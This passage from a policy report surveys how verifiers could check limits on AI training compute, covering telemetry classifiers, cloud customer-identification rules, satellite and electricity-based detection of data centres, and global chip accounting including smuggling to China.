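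Two studies from 2026 tested whether software can tell AI training from other computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, taken once a second. It covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as physics simulation and video rendering, on nine chip models ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200, a data centre chip newer than the H100. The software told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and its accuracy was over 99% on each chip model it had not seen before. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models the software had not seen before. Its method needed a sensor that cloud providers wouldn't normally have, clamped to the power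 cable of a single H200.

These results are much better than the MIT figure, but neither test comes near the scale of a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips. The small scale may matter less than it seems, because training across many chips produces regular traffic that is hard to hide, and their software caught at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-chip training in their tests. Against the most sophisticated disguises, all on single chips, it caught only 43–87% when the type of disguise was new to it.

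False alarms are a bigger problem for a cloud provider, which mostly has honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time and recognised training 98.9% of the time. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are really undeclared training. The software would flag about 20 of those and about 30 innocent ones, so three alarms in five would be wrong. (The published rates are for 30-second stretches of a job. A provider could average over weeks, but a job that resembles training probably does so for most of that time.)

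Other workloads can easily resemble training when power is the only signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on power traces generated from formulas. All five non-training loads scored as training, including an inference service whose requests came in regular waves. Two of the rules also detected one kind of training only about half the time. A cloud provider has other data besides power and would do well to use it.

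The distinction between training and inference may also be fading. Ansari warns that classification works only as long as the two leave different signatures, and that these are converging. Reinforcement learning is probably the clearest case, because a model in that stage spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving users. For now, Ansari seems about right to rate the software as deployable with a cooperative operator and near term with a hostile one. Given the new results, a flag is a decent reason to ask a customer questions, but it doesn't prove anything.

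### Executive Order 14110 and the customer rules

The United States came closest to making cloud records part of the law. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that exceeded $10^{20}$ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A large group of slowly connected machines was exempt because it would be of little use for training a large model.

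The threshold was high enough that, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, it would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training. The 38,000 H100s that could finish a $10^{26}$ run in 90 days have a combined peak speed of about $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second, well under half the threshold. The order would have required a developer to report the run without requiring anyone to report the cluster. To check that cluster owners complied, Heim and colleagues proposed spot checks and a registry of chip sales.

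The order's other demand concerned foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out raw computing power, a service called infrastructure as a service. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Banks call checks of this kind "know your customer".

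The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a vendor's blog post from 2026, still describes the final version as yet to come. The identity checks could still outlive the revoked order, though the duty to report large training runs has a weaker legal basis. The rule's text, as reproduced by Justia (2024), also draws on Executive Order 13984, which Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) dates to 2021 and says is about malicious cyber activity.

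Some export controls also apply to cloud companies. Kharon, a research firm that follows sanctions, reports that Commerce issued new guidance when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation, in 2025. Under that guidance, a cloud company may need a licence to help train models for a firm with headquarters in China if it knows that the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. VOVE ID also says that by January 2026 Commerce had added customer checks to its licence conditions for exporting advanced AI chips. If that is right, some cloud companies abroad now have to identify their customers to get the chips. But as far as these accounts describe them, neither measure requires a cloud company to total the operations each customer used.

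A law that also covered what customers run would probably be challenged in American courts. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in a Harvard law journal, that compute oversight raises serious constitutional concerns once it requires access to encrypted customer data. Checking bills and power readings doesn't require that access, which is a practical reason to start with them.

### Where the records run out

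When a customer rents from several providers, each can calculate a true upper limit on the computing it supplied but doesn't know the total. How much this matters depends on how much customers can use before a provider must report them. At 40% utilisation, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. If providers reported only customers whose upper limit with them passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, which happens at 14 million H100-hours, a developer could stay unreported by splitting the run among six providers. If reporting began at a tenth of that level, the developer would need more than 50, and there are not 50 companies that could quietly supply so much. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that a developer would have to use more than ten providers to evade a threshold just above the largest existing models. Their argument was reasonable for $10^{26}$ in 2024, but it doesn't help with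 a threshold that ordinary models passed long ago, such as the European one.

Early reporting works only if someone combines the reports and recognises when they concern the same customer. This is the best reason for identity checks, which would have to identify the real owners behind an account, not just the name on it. Providers would also have to share customer data with each other or with a regulator, which raises questions of confidentiality and competition law. Pooling records requires no new science, so it counts as near term.

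The more serious problem is that much frontier training does not involve an independent cloud provider. Google trains on its own machines, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues described OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic's to Amazon, as close enough to give both sides a motive to report falsely. When the developer owns the data centre, the bill is an internal document, so the verifier is again checking a self-report. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences for the data centres themselves. Another option is to have the chips' hardware authenticate their readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware-backed reports would give more confidence that the data really came from those chips. Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on such hardware protection when the operator is under suspicion,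 because an operator that controls the software could otherwise forge the readings.

American rules can bind American cloud companies and perhaps their resellers, but a customer can move its work to a provider in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule partly tried to address this. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, it aimed to limit China's access to computing through data centres in other countries. Sharing customer records is difficult even between allies. European courts have twice struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if American providers have to report on European customers. They suggest that providers report to the government of the customer's home country, which would then share some of the information.

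Even that would not be enough between rival countries. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services if told to, and in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to obtain data on more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. Each country would have reason to suspect that the other had altered its own cloud companies' records, or was using an oversight scheme to read its rival's. Heim and colleagues hope for an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They concede that most governments want to stop terrorist financing, whereas some may prefer to attract AI companies with looser oversight.

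## Finding data centres from satellite images and electricity use

If a developer owns its data centre, or a state suspects that a rival's cloud companies have altered their records, the verifier needs evidence that the inspected party did not supply. Satellite images can provide some of it. A large data centre needs cooling equipment, an electrical substation and a lot of power, and anyone in another country can see most of this in commercial images. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched a public dataset built on such images. The dataset is probably the best public evidence of what an outsider can learn about sites whose owners aren't hiding them.

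### How an observer finds a site

The search for data centres usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases as sources for finding sites. The United States also has free public lists, such as the Data Center Atlas, which is described in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Mapping the Future of Data Centers* (2026).

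The next step is to find the building. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

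A warehouse or factory can look much like a data centre from above, so the researchers look for a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, which are rectangular units in a row beside the building
- a substation, where high-voltage power lines reach the site (in China a building often covers it, but the cables are still visible)

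Permits provide much of the remaining detail. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the permit gives a rough idea of the site's capacity. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI data centres, which increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full power. Permit files can also contain blueprints, addresses and the owner's name. But they describe plans, which can change, and many governments don't publish them.

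### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. The calculation then goes

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

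IT power is the power capacity of the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling equipment also has to remove from lights and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better information about the site.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from this. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

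The last step is to convert power into chips:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{overhead}}.$$

The overhead factor, about 1.74 for recent NVIDIA servers, covers the network and the rest of the server. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI guesses from what the site's owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

### Abilene, building by building

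OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight large buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 2024. A June 2025 image showed chillers in place at Building 1. By late September, cars were neatly parked outside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. Crusoe, the site's developer, announced that month that the first phase, which includes both buildings, was live, but Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as fully operational.

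Each building has 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI thought Oracle could have installed 50,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips in Building 1 by then, or about one chip for every 2.06 kW. Dividing by 1.74 gives 1.2 kW for the chip itself. Epoch AI estimates the building's computing speed at 127,000 H100-equivalents, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Its estimate for all eight buildings is 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

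In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, were ready. That is exactly 103 MW per building, which matches a figure Crusoe had reported earlier. Because the two companies are business partners, their agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right. Comparing different kinds of evidence is a better test. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power each building needs, including cooling, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

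It is harder to tell when a building starts operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but in late April Oracle said that only 200 MW was operational, which is about the power of two buildings. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimated start date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. It had no announcement for Buildings 7 and 8. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Epoch AI's estimated opening date for Building 3, so Epoch AI estimated that Buildings 7 and 8 would open at the start of November.

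At 40% utilisation, the whole site could do $10^{25}$ FLOP, the European threshold, in about seven hours, so the images can't show whether OpenAI trained a model above that threshold there. They also can't show whether it used the site for training at all.

### Error and coverage

Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that it estimates at 100 MW would usually have between 70 and 140 MW. Errors of up to a factor of 2 are possible, because the amount of heat a chiller removes depends on how the operator runs it.

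The record so far looks better than that. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In others, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of an independent reference value. But Epoch AI had fitted the model to the reference data, so errors at a new site could well be larger. The model can also be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

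Converting power to computing speed adds another error, which depends on the chips. Abilene needs about 0.8 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, on a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each. Most of the difference probably comes from Huawei's chips doing less work per watt, though Epoch AI also allows for some empty racks at Horinger. An observer who knew Horinger's power but assumed it used American chips would overestimate its computing speed by a factor of about 2.6.

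Horinger shows that the method works reasonably well in a country that is unlikely to help. Epoch AI could tell that buildings were operating from the coloured smears that moving fans left in the images and, in one case, from water vapour over the cooling towers. Ownership is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, on another site in Inner Mongolia, puts the site's IT power at 221 MW but says only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Verifying a limit on each company's computing would therefore require other kinds of evidence.

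In late 2026 the dataset covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. On 3 December it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In July, *How to Catch a GPU*, written by Koopmanschap and Barten for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, had put the dataset's coverage at 15%.

Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the 46% isn't a detection rate. The rest of the world's capacity includes many ordinary, unhidden data centres that Epoch AI has not yet studied. But Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites may be too obscure for it to hear about, and that data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing.

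A government could already use the method on large sites in the open, but it would have to train its own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method lacks detailed instructions for analysing the images. A comparable model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

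### How small a site can satellites find?

A verifier looking for violations may have to find data centres that nobody has announced, so it needs to know the detection floor, the smallest facility it can expect to find. The main evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that uses satellite images to classify whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

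This is very weak evidence. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection floor could be anywhere in that range. The program's perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites that large were in the sample. If there were 20, a program that missed one large site in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding them all.

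False alarms also matter when the search covers a whole country. A program that wrongly flags one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their floor of 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, is based on this one analysis. They support it with an argument about cooling equipment, which changes as a facility gets smaller. The last column of the table shows how much training compute a facility of each size could supply in 290 days at 40% utilisation, assuming $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent.

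| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | FLOP in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant, as at one Abilene building | Yes | $10^{27}$ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Array of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly | $10^{26}$ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | Not reliably | $10^{25}$ |
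| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No | $10^{24}$ |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. It fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000, so a verifier also has to recognise that the facility's towers are unusually large.

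A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents is too small to identify by its cooling, because central chillers also serve 19% of commercial floor space in the United States, including supermarkets and mid-sized offices. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of commercial buildings.

Some much larger sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. An observer can still recognise the building if it looks like others Amazon has built, which is how the researchers identified the Mississippi site. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

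Satellite images mainly help estimate a data centre's power, so the detection floor in H100-equivalents also depends on the chips. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents, but at Horinger's it supports fewer than 5,000. As chips get more efficient, more computing will fit below the same power floor.

All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. They describe these figures as highly uncertain. There seems to be no published test in which one team hides a data centre and another looks for it, so there is little to check the figures against.

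Infrared images might help find data centres, because heat is harder to hide than equipment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider these images particularly promising for concealed sites. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that it said revealed activity inside a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The data centre belongs to a bitcoin-mining company. A thermal image can show that a building contains a lot of busy computers, but not whether they are mining cryptocurrency or training AI, since both give off heat.

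### What electricity records add

An electricity company may notice a data centre that looks like an ordinary building in satellite images. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and fairly steady. A verifier with access to utility records could therefore look for customers with a large, steady load.

Many other customers also fit this description. A 10 MW load could belong to a metal smelter, chip factory, paper mill, chemical plant, large hospital, university campus or cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A 1 MW load could belong to a hotel, cold-storage warehouse, telephone exchange or supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, Koopmanschap and Barten count millions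 of comparable customers in the United States alone.

Even a complete list of data centres would be too long to inspect if it included small sites. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), which Koopmanschap and Barten use for their counts, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW (a 70% confidence interval) and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must be between those two counts. The count above 10 MW is probably too low, because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. The number has presumably also grown since 2023. Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand sites, but visiting 30,000 would be much harder.

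A verifier with a good reading of a site's electricity use can convert it into a rough number of operations. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may only be good enough to detect large violations. One source of error is that data centres rarely run at full capacity. Epoch AI puts the average draw of the sites in its dataset at 60–80% of capacity, so a site that averages 10 MW could have a capacity of 12.5 to about 17 MW. A meter inside a declared site can give a better estimate, but the verifier has to know about the site first.

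Utility records also miss power that an owner generates itself, which it may do openly. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, Abilene uses a mix of grid power and natural gas burned on site. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival state would probably refuse. Satellites can photograph a site without the state's permission, while drones and aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to its airspace.

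Using both methods still helps, because a building that looks ordinary may draw an unusual amount of power, and a site with ordinary power use may look unusual from above. If each method missed 30% of large sites and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss only 9%. But an owner who hides a site from satellites is likely to think about its electricity supply too, so the failures would probably be correlated in the cases that matter most.

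### Why the floor matters more over time

A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents is too small to find reliably. At 40% utilisation, it would still reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about 290 days, compared with about 29 days for a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

That is a long training run, but someone who wanted to break an agreement might accept the delay. To reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in the same time, a facility would need about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which puts it at the edge of what satellites can find. Four of the proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above a set limit, which is $10^{27}$ FLOP in two of them, $10^{25}$ in one and $10^{24}$ in another. Searching for buildings could help enforce the $10^{27}$ limits, at least against owners who hide nothing. It would be little use for the lower limits, unless the violator was in a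 hurry and used a much larger site.

Better algorithms make this worse. They reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so an agreement that aims to prevent certain abilities has to keep lowering its threshold. If, for illustration, the compute needed halved every year, a model that now takes 10,000 H100-equivalents for 290 days would take only 1,250 for the same period after three years. The verifier would then have to look for facilities of about 1 MW, which look much like other facilities.

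Training across several sites has a similar effect. The chips in a training run exchange a lot of data, which used to be a strong reason to keep them in one place. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had found a way to cut the data that distant sites need to exchange by a factor of about 100. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. They also point out that a ban would give violators a new reason to spread out their training. Developers free to build openly have found it easier to use a few large data centres.

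Ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in 29 days if the slower connections between them did not slow training, which is optimistic. But a verifier with an independent 10% chance of finding each site would find at least one about 65% of the time. With a 1% chance per site, it would find at least one about 10% of the time. Spreading out therefore helps a violator only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. The evidence on cooling suggests that they are, though more sites also mean more staff and suppliers who might talk.

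Meanwhile, frontier sites are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Satellite images will probably become more useful for tracking the leading developers for as long as those developers keep building openly, even as the images become less useful for enforcing a fixed limit on what a model can do.

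### Intelligence services and whistleblowers

Intelligence services have better satellite images than the public can buy, as well as other sources, so they may be able to detect data centres below 10 MW, though nobody outside knows how far below. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that intercepting communications would help much, because a training run's distinctive traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help with underground sites, but they have to be close to the facility, so they can confirm a suspected site but aren't suited to searching a whole country.

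The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to decide where to send inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, which would also draw leads from news reports, social media posts and suppliers' records. Suppliers are useful because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Wasil and colleagues propose that an agreement include a promise not to interfere with the satellites, similar to those in the START nuclear arms treaties.

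People who work at a hidden data centre could reveal it even if it had no outward signs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million in rewards after the bank settled for $415 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar payments for reports of undeclared data centres, together with legal protection and secure ways to make contact.

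I don't expect this to transfer easily to a secret state programme, whose workers may face prison or worse for speaking to a foreign inspector.

A government could also stop its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, but this requires the state's consent and works only at sites the inspectors already know about. Staff who have moved from a secret site to a declared one might still tell inspectors about the secret one.

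Small sites are again the hardest case, since they employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres. A chip comes from one of a few factories, wherever its owner installs it, and the number of chips with no known owner limits how much computing anyone could hide.

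## Counting AI chips from factory to owner

To find out how much computing someone could be hiding, a verifier can draw up a balance of the world's AI chips:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{produced} - \text{located} - \text{retired or lost}.$$

The number of chips produced comes from factories, the number located from owners' declarations and inspections, and the number scrapped or damaged from records of those losses. Subtracting the last two from the first gives the number of chips unaccounted for. If that number were close to zero, it would rule out a large hidden cluster without a physical search. With today's public data, it is uncertain by much more than the number of chips in one such cluster.

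### Counting at the source

Very few companies make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC prints the processor on a silicon wafer, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging, usually also done at TSMC, joins the processor and memory into one unit. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work).

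Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count AI chips, because that is where the parts become a finished chip. Records from the other stages can serve as a check. Suppose a design needs eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers' records show 8 million stacks delivered for it. TSMC can't have packaged more than a million of those chips. If it reports 900,000, someone has to account for the other 800,000 stacks. Some will be in defective units and some in storage.

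Outsiders can already make a rough version of this comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the share of the world's advanced processor, memory and packaging supply that four leading chip designers use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, chip designs differ in memory, processor size and yield, so a verifier would have to work out the ratios separately for each design.

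The locations of ASML's machines show where advanced chips could be made, but not how many. They are mostly useful for ruling out a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to stay true for some years.

China's own production is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Though small, this output would probably be the hardest for foreign inspectors to count. China, in turn, would have to trust figures from companies in Taiwan, South Korea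 and the United States.

Wasil and colleagues class factory inspections among the methods that need the host state's permission. With that permission, inspectors could count finished chips now. Tracking each chip from the factory to its final rack is feasible in the near term, since it needs common records and a lot of cooperation but no new science.

### What the public estimates contain

Outsiders don't have factory records, so they start from revenue. Epoch AI takes the revenue NVIDIA reports for data centre computing, splits it among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That would be 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 2.6 million at $40,000, so any error in the price carries over into the count. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for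 sales span about a factor of 2. It is most confident about NVIDIA, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident about Amazon's own chips.

The next step is to divide the chips among owners. NVIDIA says its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, then checks the result against the companies' spending on equipment and buildings. These big buyers probably pay 5–10% less per chip than others, so Epoch AI estimates that they own 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

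Some other owners disclose more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and 850 MW of capacity a year later. From figures like these, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including some not yet installed. As a test, Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave's chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

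Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's total as 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. These figures should be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls this roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference matters to an inspector, who counts physical chips. In Epoch AI's sales data, 147,645 NVIDIA A100 chips equal only 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about a third of an H100 each, while a single GB200 counts as about two and a half.

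The table below shows roughly how the total was divided at the end of 2025. The first row is 71% of 20.2 million, using Epoch AI's share for the five largest American companies.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 |
| All others | 3.36 |

The first three rows add up to 15.7 million, so the "traced" chips seem to be those whose owners Epoch AI chose to model individually. The 3.36 million in the last row don't seem to be missing. Dozens of smaller cloud companies probably own most of them. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, and suggest that on the order of a million would still be unaccounted for. This is a judgement, and they don't derive it from data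 on individual owners.

Even a million H100-equivalents is less than the uncertainty in the table's row for TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Epoch AI estimates that they total 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not record where chips are or who uses them, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Under a strict reading of the balance, a chip counts as located only when someone can identify the building it is in. Epoch AI's map of data centres covered less than half of the world's capacity in late 2026.

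The stock also grows while the verifier is counting it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

Because shipments are growing fast, many chips are in transit at any time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If each took five weeks to go into service, about three-quarters of a million H100-equivalents would be in transit at any time. A verifier who compared sales with installed chips would then find a gap nearly as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's missing million, even if nobody were hiding chips. Unsold inventory adds to the gap between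 production and ownership. NVIDIA's was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's ownership figures leave it out.

### How much computing fits inside the error

If a million H100-equivalents really are missing and someone has gathered them in one cluster, that cluster would be about the size of the whole Abilene site. At 40% utilisation, it would also reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about seven hours. It would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, the highest training limit in the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, in 29 days. Its peak speed would be ten times $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, the highest cap on cluster speed in those proposals. Yet a million is only about 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, and a 5% margin of error would be excellent for most economic statistics.

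Satellites would probably find a cluster of that size, so the more realistic worry is that the missing chips are spread across many smaller sites. About 100,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.5% of the end-2025 stock, could reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in 290 days. In the same time, 1,000 of them, or 0.005% of the stock, could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. A global chip count alone could rule out the smaller run only if it were accurate to within 0.005%.

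Revenue estimates will never be that accurate. Factory records could come much closer, because chips are separate objects and manufacturers know how many they have made. Most of the error would then come from the other terms in the balance, especially retirements. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, reasoning that most chips are recent and last several years. That makes little difference to a study of industry trends, but a treaty verifier would have to account for retirements. If the verifier accepted owners' unchecked reports that they had scrapped 2% of the end-2025 stock, it would remove about 400,000 H100-equivalents from its count. The risk is somewhat smaller with old chips, since it takes about three A100s to match the computing power of one H100, but the verifier would still want to see them destroyed.

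### Smuggling to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The trade that evades these rules is the best evidence of how many chips can disappear from an ordinary, loosely monitored supply chain.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

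Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The one-quarter figure is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

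The second estimate starts from the Chinese grey market. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and arrives at about 700,000 chips.

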